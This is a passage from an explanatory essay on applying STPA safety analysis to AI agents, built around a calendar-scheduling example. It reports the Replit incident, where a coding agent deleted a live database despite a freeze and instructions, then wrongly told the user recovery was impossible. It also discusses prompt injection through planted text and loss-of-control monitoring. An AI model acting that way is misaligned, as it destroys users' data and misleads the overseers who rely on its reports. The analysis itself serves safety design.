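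The team then examined one control action in detail, the data scientists' changes to the model version or its instructions. They noticed that nothing in their design ensured that an operator would look at the dashboard, or keep looking after too many false alarms. They added automated alerts, a process for removing false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator every month. The later steps of STPA improved the design here in a way that a longer list of hazards would not have.

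The breadth was useful in at least one case. The team say they would not have anticipated many of the hazards without the analysis, and one example they give is that the system "recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". This hazard is a good one by the handbook's standards and could lead to someone's death, but it is not among the three they pursued, and they give no reason for their choice. They wanted to show that the method works for everyday harms, so they may not have meant the three to be the most important. A developer who copied the procedure could still improve the dashboard but leave the assistant recommending trails in dangerous weather.

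The missing dashboard is also not a hazard in the handbook's sense, because it is the absence of a particular solution. Inverting it gives the constraint "the system must have a dashboard", and one of the team's controller ideas was to develop one. If the team had written "recommendations get worse without anyone noticing", they could have compared a dashboard with other ways of noticing. They also proposed letting users connect social media or fitness accounts for better personalisation, which would give the system more private data to leak.

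The number of hazards is weak evidence that the list is complete. The original entries overlapped heavily, with an average of 23 going into each of the final 50, and the team did not compare their list with one made by safety experts. Language models have since taken on more of this work, which brings its own problems. For example, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* identifies the danger that a tampered system description could steer the analysis. The two-dollar cost also excludes the reader's time, which comes to almost ten hours for 1,159 hazards at half a minute each. Hong and his colleagues found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and they leave it to developers to judge severity and decide where to focus.

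### Choosing what to address

Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, much as PHASE limits the number of losses. Grouping makes a list easier to read, but it doesn't help a team decide what to work on first.

One way to rank hazards is by severity alone. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson sorts the losses for a robot that services the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles into three levels. Loss of the shuttle and its crew is level 1, damage that delays a launch is level 2, and damage to the robot is level 3. Each hazard can then take the level of the worst loss it leads to. This requires no forecast, and it would have put the dangerous trails ahead of the missing dashboard. It works less well when almost any hazard could lead to a severe loss. H-2 could leave someone without urgent treatment and H-1 could lead to someone losing a job, so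 a team that always assumes the worst outcome will put both at the top.

Many engineers therefore combine severity with likelihood in a risk matrix. In the American military's version, a catastrophic but improbable event gets the same rating, "medium", as a negligible event that happens frequently. Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), argues that people cannot accurately estimate the likelihood of such events. The official assessors of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter considered only backup hardware and careful software development, and rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. Leveson and her colleagues used STPA to find realistic ways this loss could happen, including some in which no part fails. Leveson calls such evidence anecdotal, and it comes from her own team's projects.

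Leveson would keep the matrix but replace likelihood with the strength of the available controls. The strongest controls eliminate a cause through design. The next strongest make the cause less common, followed by those that detect it and limit its effects, and finally training and procedures. For an agent, an instruction not to mention private matters seems closest to training and procedures, while a notification tool that accepts only a new time and no free text would be among the strongest controls. Leveson acknowledges that this ranking assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely. The ranking also depends on knowing the causes, so at this stage a team can only make a rough estimate.

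Doshi and colleagues want developers to consider likelihood when deciding which risks to accept. An agent may run thousands of times a day, so its developer can at least count how often something goes wrong, but people disagree about whether such counts predict what a language model will do next. SAE J3307, the first STPA standard for all industries, covers risk estimation in an appendix, according to Vernacchia's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025).

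A third option is to rank each hazard by the most important loss it is linked to, using the stakeholders' ranking of the losses. Leveson's improved matrix also starts from such a ranking. Analysts can then order hazards of equal rank by the strength of the available controls. For the calendar agent, this would be enough to set the order of work without dropping any of the four hazards.

However, the inherited rank can hide whose interests a hazard concerns. An employer who ranks confidential business information (L-5) first and Dana's privacy (L-2) last would still put H-1 at the top, because H-1 is linked to both losses. The developer might then protect only the business information and consider H-1 dealt with. To avoid this, the analyst should check SC-1a separately for each loss that H-1 can lead to.

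## Describing an AI agent as a controller

SC-1a requires every outgoing message to contain only information that its recipients may see, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for this. The user, the developer, the agent, and the companies that supply the model and the tools all affect what an email contains. In STPA's second step, the analyst models the control structure and can then assign each constraint to a controller able to meet it.

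### The parts of a control loop

A control structure consists of loops like the one on the Mars Polar Lander. In each loop, a controller issues control actions to a controlled process and uses feedback to update its process model. The controller's control algorithm is the rule it uses to choose an action based on that model. A human controller's rule may come from training or written procedures.

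Analysts usually draw the structure with authority running from top to bottom, so control actions point down and feedback points up. One component can belong to two loops. For example, an aircraft's automation controls the brakes, while the flight crew controls the automation.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence. A high temperature reading may lead a controller to turn on a fan, but the sensor doesn't control the fan, because it has no goal and no authority. They also distinguish control from obedience. A downward arrow means that a controller can send a command, but the recipient may not carry it out. Air traffic control has authority over pilots, even though a pilot may disobey an instruction when safety requires it.

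These notions map onto an AI agent as follows:

| Notion | In an AI agent | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The language model and the code that runs its tool calls | The calendar agent |
| Control action | A tool call | `update_event` moves the meeting with Bob to three o'clock |
| Feedback | A tool result | The calendar service confirms the move or returns an error |
| Process model | What the agent treats as true; the context window is the visible part | The text shows a meeting and a medical appointment at noon |
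| Control algorithm | The trained weights | Whatever leads the model to move the meeting and not the appointment |

The context window is the text the model can use when it chooses its next step. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, and the tool calls and results so far. The weights are numbers set during training, and they determine what the model does with this text.

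Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, arrive at a similar mapping from control theory, the mathematics of feedback systems. They treat the context as part of the controller's internal state and write the output of a tool as

z(t) = T(I(t − τ))

Here *I* is the information available to the agent and *τ* is a delay, so the agent's information at time *t* comes from an earlier moment. If the user adds an event just after the agent calls `list_events`, the agent will choose a new time for the meeting based on an outdated calendar.

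The agent decides when to call `list_events`, so the call can count as a control action even though it changes nothing in the calendar. If the analyst lists it as a control action rather than treating it purely as feedback, the next step of STPA will also cover what happens when the agent changes the calendar without checking it first.

### The calendar agent's control structure

With the people and companies around it, the calendar agent's control structure looks like this:

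| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model | Trains it, releases new versions, withdraws old ones | Test results, usage data, complaints from developers |
| Tool provider | The code of the tools | Writes and updates it | Error reports |
| Developer | The agent | Chooses the model and tools, writes the standing instructions, sets permissions | Logs, test results, complaints from users |
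| User | The agent, and the calendar directly | Approves or rejects proposals, edits events, switches the agent off | The agent's messages, the calendar itself |
| Agent | The calendar service and the email service | Calls its three tools | Tool results |

The calendar service is at the bottom, because it stores the events and carries out changes to them. The agent is in the middle, so it controls the calendar and is also a controlled process that the user and the developer direct. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* places its coding agent in the same position. There, an oversight team is at the top, the company's codebase is at the bottom, and the software engineers and the agent are in between, where they both give and take direction.

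Attendees have no row because they have no authority over the agent, although their actions affect it. If Bob moves a meeting, for example, the change may trigger the agent. The analyst could add more rows at the top. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* points out that STPA also allows for controllers such as government regulation.

The analyst could also split the bottom row into the model and the ordinary code that runs its tool calls, much as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* separates its model from the gate that controls exports. That code could refuse a call, so the developer could use it to enforce constraints outside the model.

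### Responsibilities and missing feedback

Once the controllers are known, the analyst gives each one responsibilities derived from the system-level constraints. The analyst then works out what the controller must know to meet each responsibility, and which feedback could provide it. For the calendar agent, three of the responsibilities would be:

| Responsibility | What the agent must know | Where this could come from |
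|---|---|---|
| Tell attendees about a new time [SC-2a] | Whether the change went through, and who is attending | `update_event` and `list_events` |
| Leave out what a recipient may not see [SC-1a] | What each recipient may see | A privacy setting on the event, if `list_events` returns one |
| Notice when someone still has the old time [SC-2b] | Whether each attendee has learned the new time | None of the three tools |

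The last row shows a gap in the published design. Doshi and colleagues justify using an agent partly on the grounds that it may negotiate over email, but none of its three tools can read a reply. If it proposed three o'clock to Bob and he refused, it could not read his refusal. The developer could add a tool for reading email, but this would also expose the model to text from strangers. Alternatively, the user could take on SC-2b, since the replies go to the user's inbox.

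The same exercise can reveal responsibilities that nobody holds. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applied a related method to the published safety frameworks of frontier AI companies. The analysis found four control actions with no named person or team to carry them out:

- keeping access policies up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
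- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI system
- reporting incidents.

The frameworks also name someone who can expand a deployment, but nobody who can reduce it. The companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, so the finding covers only what outsiders can verify. A developer could check a calendar agent for the same gap by asking who may expand its access and who may reduce it.

### Where the mapping strains

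The control algorithm is the part of the controller model that fits an AI agent worst. On the Mars Polar Lander, an engineer could have read the code and found the condition for shutting off the engines. An agent's weights contain no comparable line of code about private appointments. This is a bigger problem for explaining unsafe commands than for identifying them. Without knowing how the model composes emails, an analyst can tell that an email to Bob must not mention the illness, but if the model does mention it, the analyst will struggle to say why.

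An agent's process model is only partly visible. Engineers can see from the context window that the agent received the title "STD treatment appointment", but not whether the model treated the title as private. The model also has assumptions from its training that may never appear in the text, such as how long a medical appointment usually lasts. Engineers could inspect the variable that held the lander's false belief, but they may have to infer an agent's false belief from its behaviour.

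The context window also mixes control actions with other information, which a control structure keeps separate. An aircraft's computer receives the pilot's commands and the sensor readings as different kinds of signal, but an agent receives both instructions and data as text. Doshi and colleagues note that a tool's output can influence all of the model's later reasoning. Suppose an event's description contains the sentence "Always tell attendees why a meeting has moved." The user may have written it as an instruction, or Bob may have added it as a suggestion. The user's instruction would be a control action and Bob's suggestion would only be information, but the model may treat them alike. Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions in the data that an agent reads.

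Finally, an agent may be able to change the structure while it runs. Eslami and Yu define agency as authority over the elements of the control architecture during operation, and they divide it into five levels:

1. The controller follows a fixed policy.
2. It adapts internally and accumulates memory.
3. It chooses among existing tools and strategies.
4. It rearranges its own workflow.
5. It revises its own goals.

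The calendar agent is roughly at level 3, so its control structure stays the same while it works. If the developer let it install new tools from a public library, the analyst's diagram of that structure could soon lack a component the agent had added. An analyst can partly deal with this by listing "add a tool" as a control action and deciding who has to approve it. Eslami and Yu are more concerned with stability, and warn that changes that are manageable separately, such as adapting and switching strategies, can interact badly. They include a term in their equations for the ambiguity of instructions in ordinary language, but set it to zero and leave it for future work. This omits a large part of the problem for an agent that takes such instructions.

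### Instructions the agent may not follow

Suppose the developer writes "Never mention private reasons in emails" in the agent's standing instructions. This instruction is a control action from the developer to the agent, and it fits the control structure well because STPA never assumes that a controlled process obeys. It would be a mistake to record SC-1a as enforced because the instruction exists. Doshi and colleagues point out that a model interprets such requirements only probabilistically. The instruction may make leaks rarer, but the agent can still send an email that mentions private reasons.

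In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin said that a "code and action freeze" was in force and that he had explicitly told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible".

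In control terms, Lemkin had issued the right command, but the agent still had access to delete the data. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since one enforced in software would have blocked the deletion. NDTV reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, in Masad's words "to prevent this categorically". Replit also began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change the code. If the separation works, it protects the production data even when the model ignores an instruction.

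The feedback to Lemkin was also unreliable. Fortune reports that the agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he then recovered it manually. When he questioned the agent, it said it had panicked. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated it afterwards and nobody can check it against the weights. Lemkin's process model depended on messages from the process he was trying to control. A user therefore needs some feedback that doesn't pass through the agent. For example, the calendar agent's user can open the calendar and the sent emails.

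Better feedback may still come too late. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies commands with the wrong timing or duration as a particular difficulty, because AI can act much faster than its human controllers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI describe reviewing their internal agents' activity after a session ends. These reviews can lead to better instructions or permissions for later sessions, but they happen too late to stop an agent from sending an email.

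### Adapting STPA to trained models

Researchers disagree about how much STPA has to change when a controller is a trained model. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, mostly vehicles, ships and robots. Of the 31 papers, 14 used the method unmodified. Only two modelled how developers built the system as well as how it operated. Every paper surveyed treated a trained model as a single component, without looking inside it.

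Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA, which keeps STPA's steps but extends the control structure to cover the stages of development, from preparing the data through training and evaluation to deployment. A developer's choices therefore become control actions. DeepSTPA also divides the model into its layers. They tried it on an emergency braking system that had learned when to brake by trial and error. At the development stage, they identified an incomplete reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour during training. If the developer forgets to include a goal in it, the trained system may brake wrongly. Inside the model, they identified a layer that discards too much information from its input.

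Qi and colleagues' comparison of DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA is weak evidence because they rated both methods themselves and did not have independent analysts apply them. They judged that DeepSTPA identifies hazards "comprehensively" and STPA "partially", but that DeepSTPA takes more time and is more complex. They chose a published STPA of a braking system as the baseline. Some of their unsafe control actions, such as the badly sized layer, are design flaws rather than commands.

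A developer who rents a model from a provider can rarely examine its layers or training, so the provider would have to do most of DeepSTPA. But the developer can treat the choice of model version as a control action, because a new version may respond differently to the same standing instructions even if nothing else in the agent has changed.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, make a more radical change. Their method is for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The result is a policy, a neural network that turns observations directly into actions. They argue that an analyst can't divide such a network into the usual control elements, and that analysing every possible situation at once would be intractable. They therefore reinterpret the steps:

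| STPA | RL-STPA |
|---|---|
| Define losses, hazards and constraints | The same |
| Model the control structure | Divide the mission into subtasks, mainly by phase |
| Identify unsafe control actions | Test the trained policy on each subtask and look for unsafe behaviour |
| Identify loss scenarios | Add disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delays, and study the failures |
| Derive requirements | Limit the conditions of use, or change the training and repeat the analysis |

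They tried this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They trained one policy for the whole mission and divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Their published results are for obstacle avoidance. With a single tree in the way, the drone's success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind speed (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
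| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The rate was 90% with three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the training had included too little wind. They added training stages at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not report whether the drone improved.

They also concluded that the original policy was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. This is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, which lists violating the minimum separation of 0.25 metres from obstacles as a hazard. The drone violated it even with one tree and no wind. The definition of a hazard is meant to prevent calling such flights safe just because the drone was lucky enough not to crash. The number of flights was also small. Even 20 successes in 20 flights would be compatible with a true failure rate of more than one in ten.

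An agent that uses tools doesn't need most of this reinterpretation, because its commands are already distinct. A call to `update_event` appears in a log, whereas an analyst has to decide which stretch of the drone's behaviour to label "obstacle avoidance". The control structure can therefore stay as it is. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reports that ordinary STPA needed little adaptation for a coding agent, although that analysis relied on public documents and did not test whether its hazards occur in practice. RL-STPA's more useful idea is to run experiments when nobody can read the decision rule. For example, a developer could give the calendar agent hundreds of invented appointments and see which kinds of title appear in its emails.

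### Several agents in one structure

The calendar already has two controllers, because the user can edit it by hand while the agent is working. Suppose the agent reads the calendar and decides to move Bob's meeting to three o'clock. Meanwhile, the user phones Bob and moves it to four. If the agent then carries out its plan, it overwrites the time the user and Bob just agreed on. Each controller acted reasonably on the information it had. The calendar service could prevent this by rejecting the agent's edit if the event has changed since the agent last read it.

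It gets harder when Bob has his own agent. The user's agent moves the meeting to three, which conflicts with something in Bob's calendar. Bob's agent then moves it back to noon, which triggers the user's agent again. Both agents work as designed, but the attendees receive a stream of contradictory emails. Leveson and Thomas warn that when controllers share a process, they may make false assumptions about each other and nobody may feel responsible for the result. A chain of command can avoid this. For example, only the organiser's agent might be allowed to move a meeting, while other agents could only propose a time. This makes changes slower and dependent on the organiser's agent.

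An agent can also direct other agents. The developer might split the calendar agent into a planner, which resolves conflicts, and a writer, which drafts and sends the emails. The writer is then a controlled process for the planner and a controller of the email service. The planner may pass on all its information, relying on the writer to remove private details, while the writer treats whatever it receives as fit to send. SC-1a would then apply to the system as a whole, but neither agent would carry it out. Telling the planner to instruct the writer to be discreet would not reliably prevent this, because a model may not follow the instruction.

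It would be safer for the planner to pass only the event's name, its new time and the attendees, in a fixed format. The writer can't leak the medical appointment if it never receives that information. This gives the responsibility to the planner, which handles the private information, and the developer can enforce the format in code. A person still has to be accountable for the rule and keep it up to date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found this accountability missing from the published frameworks too. They describe controls such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands without specifying who writes the policies behind them.

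No such person exists for the two calendar agents if they come from different companies. Neither developer can control the other's agent, so each has to treat the other agent as part of the environment and assume that it will move the meeting at the worst possible moment. Either developer could still break the loop by having their own agent ask its user before moving the same meeting a second time.

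## Finding unsafe control actions

The calendar agent needs to move events and send emails, so the designers can't remove either ability. In the third step of STPA, the analyst works out when each command becomes unsafe. An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas stress the context because engineers would never include a command that was unsafe in every situation.

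### The five parts

An unsafe control action has five parts. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) illustrates them with a computer that shifts a moving vehicle into park. The table below shows that example next to one for the calendar agent. Each example's hazard numbers refer to a different list.

| Part | Vehicle | Calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The computer | The agent |
| Type | gives | gives |
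| Control action | the shift-to-park command | the `send_email` command |
| Context | while the vehicle is moving | when the draft contains information private from the recipient and the user has not authorised its disclosure |
| Link to a hazard | [H-1] | [H-1] |

Leveson and Thomas warn against giving the result in place of the context, as in "the agent emails Bob, which reveals the illness". This leaves out the condition that someone would have to check before the email goes out. They also warn against describing the controller's belief, as in "the agent emails Bob because it takes the title to be harmless". The belief is a cause, and causes belong to the next step. The context should describe the actual state, which is that the title is private from Bob.

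The analyst also does not rely on existing safeguards. The company's mail server might hold back messages with medical terms, but in the worst case it misses this one, so the entry stays on the list.

Linking each unsafe control action to a hazard helps the analyst check the work. Suppose the analyst writes that the agent sends Bob five emails about one change. This leads to none of the four hazards, so either a hazard is missing from the list or the entry doesn't belong. Here the analyst should remove the entry, unless the stakeholders want to count annoyance as a loss after all.

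### Four ways to be unsafe

The rows of the next table are the four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the two tools that change something, the analyst might write:

| | `update_event` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not move an event after telling attendees its new time [H-2] | The agent does not notify an attendee of a change [H-2] |
| Given | The agent moves an event without approval from anyone with authority over it [H-3]; it adds a private reason to a description that other attendees can read [H-1] | The agent sends information private from the recipient without authorisation [H-1]; it gives an attendee the wrong time [H-2] |
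| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent moves a meeting before the user has answered its proposal [H-3] | The agent announces a new time before the calendar service has confirmed the change [H-2]; it notifies an attendee more than *X* minutes after the change [H-2] |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply to a single call | Does not apply to a single call |

Nothing in the table leads to H-4, the retention of deleted events, because neither tool affects the logs. The developer decides how long to keep the logs, so the analyst has to look among the developer's commands for the unsafe control action that leads to H-4.

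Much of the danger in a tool call comes from its inputs. For commands with parameters, Leveson and Thomas ask the analyst to consider whether the amount could be too small or too large, or the direction wrong. Their example is an aircraft's brakes, which may brake too weakly or pull to one side. In a roughly similar way, an email can contain too little information (omitting the new time) or too much (including the diagnosis), or go to the wrong Bob. Each of these errors needs its own entry.

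Duration matters for a standing permission, but not for a call to `send_email`, which happens only once. Suppose the user lets the agent send emails without approval during a week's holiday. If the permission still applies a month later, the agent can send a draft that the user would have stopped. If the user withdraws it just after the agent has moved a meeting, Bob may never hear of the change. The user issues both of these unsafe control actions, so an analyst who examines only the agent's tools will miss them.

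The analyst could instead treat granting and withdrawing the permission as two separate commands. A permission that lasts too long then counts as a withdrawal that comes too late.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but an analyst who has entered something under each one may still have missed most of the contexts that belong there. The categories also took time to settle. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, reports that early applications of STPA left out "applied too long". The method gained it in 2011, after a more systematic procedure revealed hazardous actions that nobody had found before.

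### Listing the contexts systematically

That procedure replaces the search for dangerous situations with a list of all combinations. Thomas treats a context as a set of conditions, each of which gives one variable a value, such as "train motion: stopped". These are the variables that the controller's process model has to contain, and the analyst derives them from the hazards. If a train's doors must not open while it is moving, for example, motion has to be one of the variables. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

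1. List the possible values of each variable.
2. Write down every combination of values.
3. For each combination, judge whether giving the command leads to a hazard, and whether giving it too early or too late would.
4. Judge separately whether withholding the command leads to a hazard.

One advantage is that checkable conditions replace vague words about timing. Thomas considers a space station's robotic arm that must not capture a vehicle "too early". Engineers can do little with "too early", but they can design for "must not capture the vehicle while its thrusters are on". Similarly, "the agent emails too early" becomes "the agent announces a new time while the change is unconfirmed".

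The judgements also allow a program to generate requirements. For one controller and one command, let *G(c)* mean that giving the command in context *c* leads to a hazard, and *W(c)* that withholding it does. Let *R(c)* mean that the requirements have the controller give the command in *c*. In simplified notation, Thomas's two rules are:

G(c) ⇒ not R(c)

W(c) ⇒ R(c)

If *G(c)* and *W(c)* are both true, no requirement can satisfy both rules, and the program reports a conflict. If acting and not acting lead to the same hazard, Thomas considers the design fundamentally flawed. If they lead to different hazards, two safety goals conflict. A program could resolve this by choosing the less important hazard, but he thinks engineers should usually look for a design that avoids both.

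Thomas's *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* describes an emergency on a moving train in which either opening the doors or keeping them shut could kill passengers. His solution is to move the passengers to other cars, stop the train, and then open the doors. The door controller can't do this alone, so the engineers change other parts of the train to resolve the conflict.

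### Sixteen contexts for one email

For the calendar agent, consider the command to send an email that the agent has already drafted. Four yes/no variables describe the context:

- **Attendee:** the recipient attends the event that changed. The clinic counts as attending the medical appointment.
- **Notice due:** the recipient should hear of the change and has not yet heard.
- **Private:** the draft contains data that is private from the recipient.
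- **Authorised:** the user has authorised the disclosure.

Sending is hazardous when the draft is private and the user has not authorised it, because this leads to H-1. Withholding is hazardous when the recipient is an attendee and a notice is due, because this leads to H-2. A notice may also be due to someone else, such as an assistant who likes to know about changes, but missing it is only an inconvenience. The four variables give 2⁴ = 16 contexts, one in each cell:

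| | Not private, not authorised | Not private, authorised | Private, authorised | Private, not authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not an attendee, no notice due** | Either | Either | Either | Do not send |
| **Not an attendee, notice due** | Either | Either | Either | Do not send |
| **Attendee, no notice due** | Either | Either | Either | Do not send |
| **Attendee, notice due** | Send | Send | Send | Conflict |

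Sending is hazardous in the four contexts of the right-hand column, and withholding is hazardous in the four contexts of the bottom row. Both are hazardous in the one context where the column and row meet. Of the other contexts, the agent must not send in three and must send in three. Neither choice is hazardous in the remaining nine, so the choice there can depend on the agent's ordinary purpose. Thomas accounts for that purpose by judging the same contexts a second time against the system's functions, which also reveals whether any function requires a hazardous action.

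The conflict occurs in Bob's case. The agent has moved the meeting and must notify him, but the draft mentions the medical appointment, so the agent needs a further action. If it redacts the draft, the context moves from the right-hand column to the left-hand column, where sending is safe. If it asks the user and the user agrees, the context moves one column to the left, where sending is also safe. Redaction works here because Bob needs only the new time, and it is more dependable because the user may refuse or take longer than *X* minutes to answer.

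Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements, one on each side of this conflict. Each is reasonable, and a developer could test them separately without noticing a problem. The table shows the context in which an agent that can only send or withhold the draft must break one of them.

Some conflicts are harder to resolve. In his slides, Thomas analyses a valve that can isolate a steam generator in a nuclear power plant. This analysis also uses four two-valued variables. Three indicate whether a particular pipe or tube has ruptured, and the fourth indicates whether the other support systems can provide enough cooling. Both closing the valve and leaving it open are hazardous in seven of the 16 contexts, those in which something has ruptured and the other systems are inadequate. Closing the valve cuts off the only working cooling, while leaving it open may spread contamination or cool the reactor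 too fast. Thomas suggests it may be best to leave it open for limited cooling until the operators find a solution.

The calendar agent has a different difficulty, which is knowing which context it is in. Thomas notes that a controller can avoid hazardous contexts only if its process model contains the variables that define them. A train has sensors for speed and position. The calendar agent can look up the attendees, and the developer's code can record which notices have gone out and what the user has authorised, but no tool reports whether a draft is private from Bob. The developer can easily make the 16 judgements about sending in advance, but the agent has to work out the "private" variable each time it writes an email.

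### How the table grows

The 16 contexts omit Dana's consent, because the user's authorisation counts as enough even for information about her. The analyst can add a fifth variable for whether any of the private data concerns another person who has not agreed to its release. The table then has 32 rows, eight of them impossible because they combine such data with a draft that contains no private data. Sending is now hazardous in 12 contexts instead of four. There are three conflicts instead of one, and asking the user no longer resolves all of them.

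In general, *n* yes/no variables give 2ⁿ contexts. The analyst judges each context for giving and for withholding, so *k* tools require *k* × 2ⁿ⁺¹ judgements, without counting those about timing. An extra tool adds one more table, while an extra variable doubles every table. New tools often bring variables with them. A tool for reading email, for instance, makes it relevant whether a stranger wrote the text that the agent is acting on. If each new tool brings one variable that matters to all the others, the work grows like this:

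| Tools | Variables | Contexts per tool | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 96 |
| 4 | 5 | 32 | 256 |
| 6 | 7 | 128 | 1,536 |
| 10 | 11 | 2,048 | 40,960 |

At half a minute each, the first row takes 48 minutes and the last more than 340 hours. Variables with more than two values add to the time. In his slides, Thomas adds the value "unknown" to each variable in the train's process model. Doing the same for the email would give 3⁴ = 81 contexts, but it is worth considering because the developer would have to decide what the agent does when it can't tell whether a title is private.

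Thomas offers several ways to keep the work manageable. The analyst can start with broad variables, such as "emergency" for anything that requires an evacuation, and distinguish fire from toxic gas later. The analyst can also merge rows. For example, keeping the doors shut on a moving train leads to none of the listed hazards, whatever the values of the other three variables, so one row covers eight contexts. The most powerful technique is to write rules and have a program fill in the table. Thomas reports defining tables with hundreds of rows using only a few rules. A program can also find rows that no rule covers and rows where rules conflict.

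The email table needs only two rules, one for sending and one for withholding. This saves most of the work, but it means nobody looks at the individual rows. If a rule leaves out Dana, every row it fills in is wrong, and the program cannot detect the error.

In an earlier report with the same title as his thesis, Thomas (2012) calls the engineers' remaining work a "trimming exercise", because the generated list contains every possible hazardous action and they only have to remove the harmless ones. This is true only if the list of variables and values is complete, and Thomas acknowledges in his thesis that people still have to find those. He also shows there how easy it is to miss a value. For example, "door open" and "door closed" leave out a door that is partly open. "Private" and "not private" similarly leave out a draft that never states the illness but from which Bob could still infer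 it.

### Harm from a sequence of calls

So far, the analyst has judged one command at a time. That would miss the problem in the 2025 GitHub case that Doshi and colleagues cite, in which data flowed from a private repository to a public place. Suppose the analyst examines the command to publish, using variables for whether the destination is public and whether the agent has permission to write there. Both variables have the same values in the harmful case as in many harmless ones. The harmful case differs because the agent read private data in an earlier call.

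The context therefore has to carry history. It can be written as

c = (s, h)

where *s* is the present state and *h* is whatever matters about the earlier calls. The unsafe control action then becomes: the agent publishes text in a public place when the text draws on private data and nobody with authority over that data has approved its release. Leveson and Thomas allow previous actions in a context, so this requires no change to the method. The email table already does it, since a notice is due only because the agent has changed an event and has not yet told the recipient.

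Older examples of STPA also include commands whose order matters. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* describes a system with a water valve and a catalyst valve. The water valve must be fully open before the catalyst valve opens, and the catalyst valve must be fully closed before the water valve closes. The controller doesn't need to remember whether the water valve was opened, because it can check the valve's position. But a paragraph ready for publication has no reliable sign of which file its contents came from, so something has to keep a record of the source.

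Recording every sequence of tool calls is impractical, because 10 tools allow 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences of five calls. The analyst can instead summarise the past in a few yes/no variables, such as "the agent has read private data". Three of these multiply the number of contexts by only eight, however many calls came before. Choosing the variables is the hard part, because a dangerous history and a safe one look the same if the summary omits the fact that distinguishes them.

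A summary can also be too coarse. `list_events` returns all events with their details, so "the agent has read private data" would be true almost as soon as the calendar agent starts work. If the developer used this variable in the email table instead of "the draft contains private data", every notice to an attendee would be a conflict unless the user had authorised disclosure, so the agent would have to ask before sending almost any notice. A more precise variable, such as "this draft draws on private data", avoids this problem but is harder to determine, because everything the model has read is in its context window when it writes the draft.

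Starting from hazards helps an analyst find the relevant history. The hazard "private content becomes publicly readable" specifies both the origin of the data and its destination, whereas the inputs of a publishing command specify only the text and the destination. This is easy to see for GitHub now that the case is known. Before an incident, an analyst could go through the tools in ordered pairs and ask what happens if the output of one reaches the input of the other. One such pair would be reading a private file and then publishing. Three tools give nine pairs and 10 tools give 100, which is manageable. Pairs don't cover every longer chain, but they do cover its first and last calls if the analyst assumes that data can pass through any number of steps in between.

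Some histories span more than one run of the system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists a case in which the rules governing the tool (its "constitution") change between runs, and another in which the tool attributes two of its outputs to different model versions without disclosing this. An analyst who looked at only one of the runs might find nothing wrong.

The history may also be divided between controllers. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extends STPA to unsafe combinations of commands from several controllers, including those that arise when authority overlaps, passes from one controller to another, or leaves a gap. To limit the number of combinations, an algorithm groups similar ones at a more abstract level. Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of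 the same system had missed. If the developer splits the calendar agent into a planner and a writer, the writer never calls `list_events`, so its own history contains no private data. When the planner passes data to the writer, it has to include a record of where the data came from.

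## Explaining how unsafe control actions come about

The analysis of `update_event` and `send_email` produced nine unsafe control actions. An entry such as "the agent sends information private from the recipient without authorisation" describes what must not happen, but not where a developer should intervene. In STPA's fourth step, the analyst looks for causes and writes them up as loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* requires these scenarios to explain why a controller would give or withhold a command unsafely, and why a safe command would be carried out wrongly or not at all.

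Safe commands also need analysis because a hazard can arise even when the controller decides correctly. In one aircraft example, the computer commands the brakes and they engage, but the wheels slide on a wet runway and the plane doesn't slow down. Similarly, the calendar agent may notify Bob promptly, but a spam filter may hold the email back.

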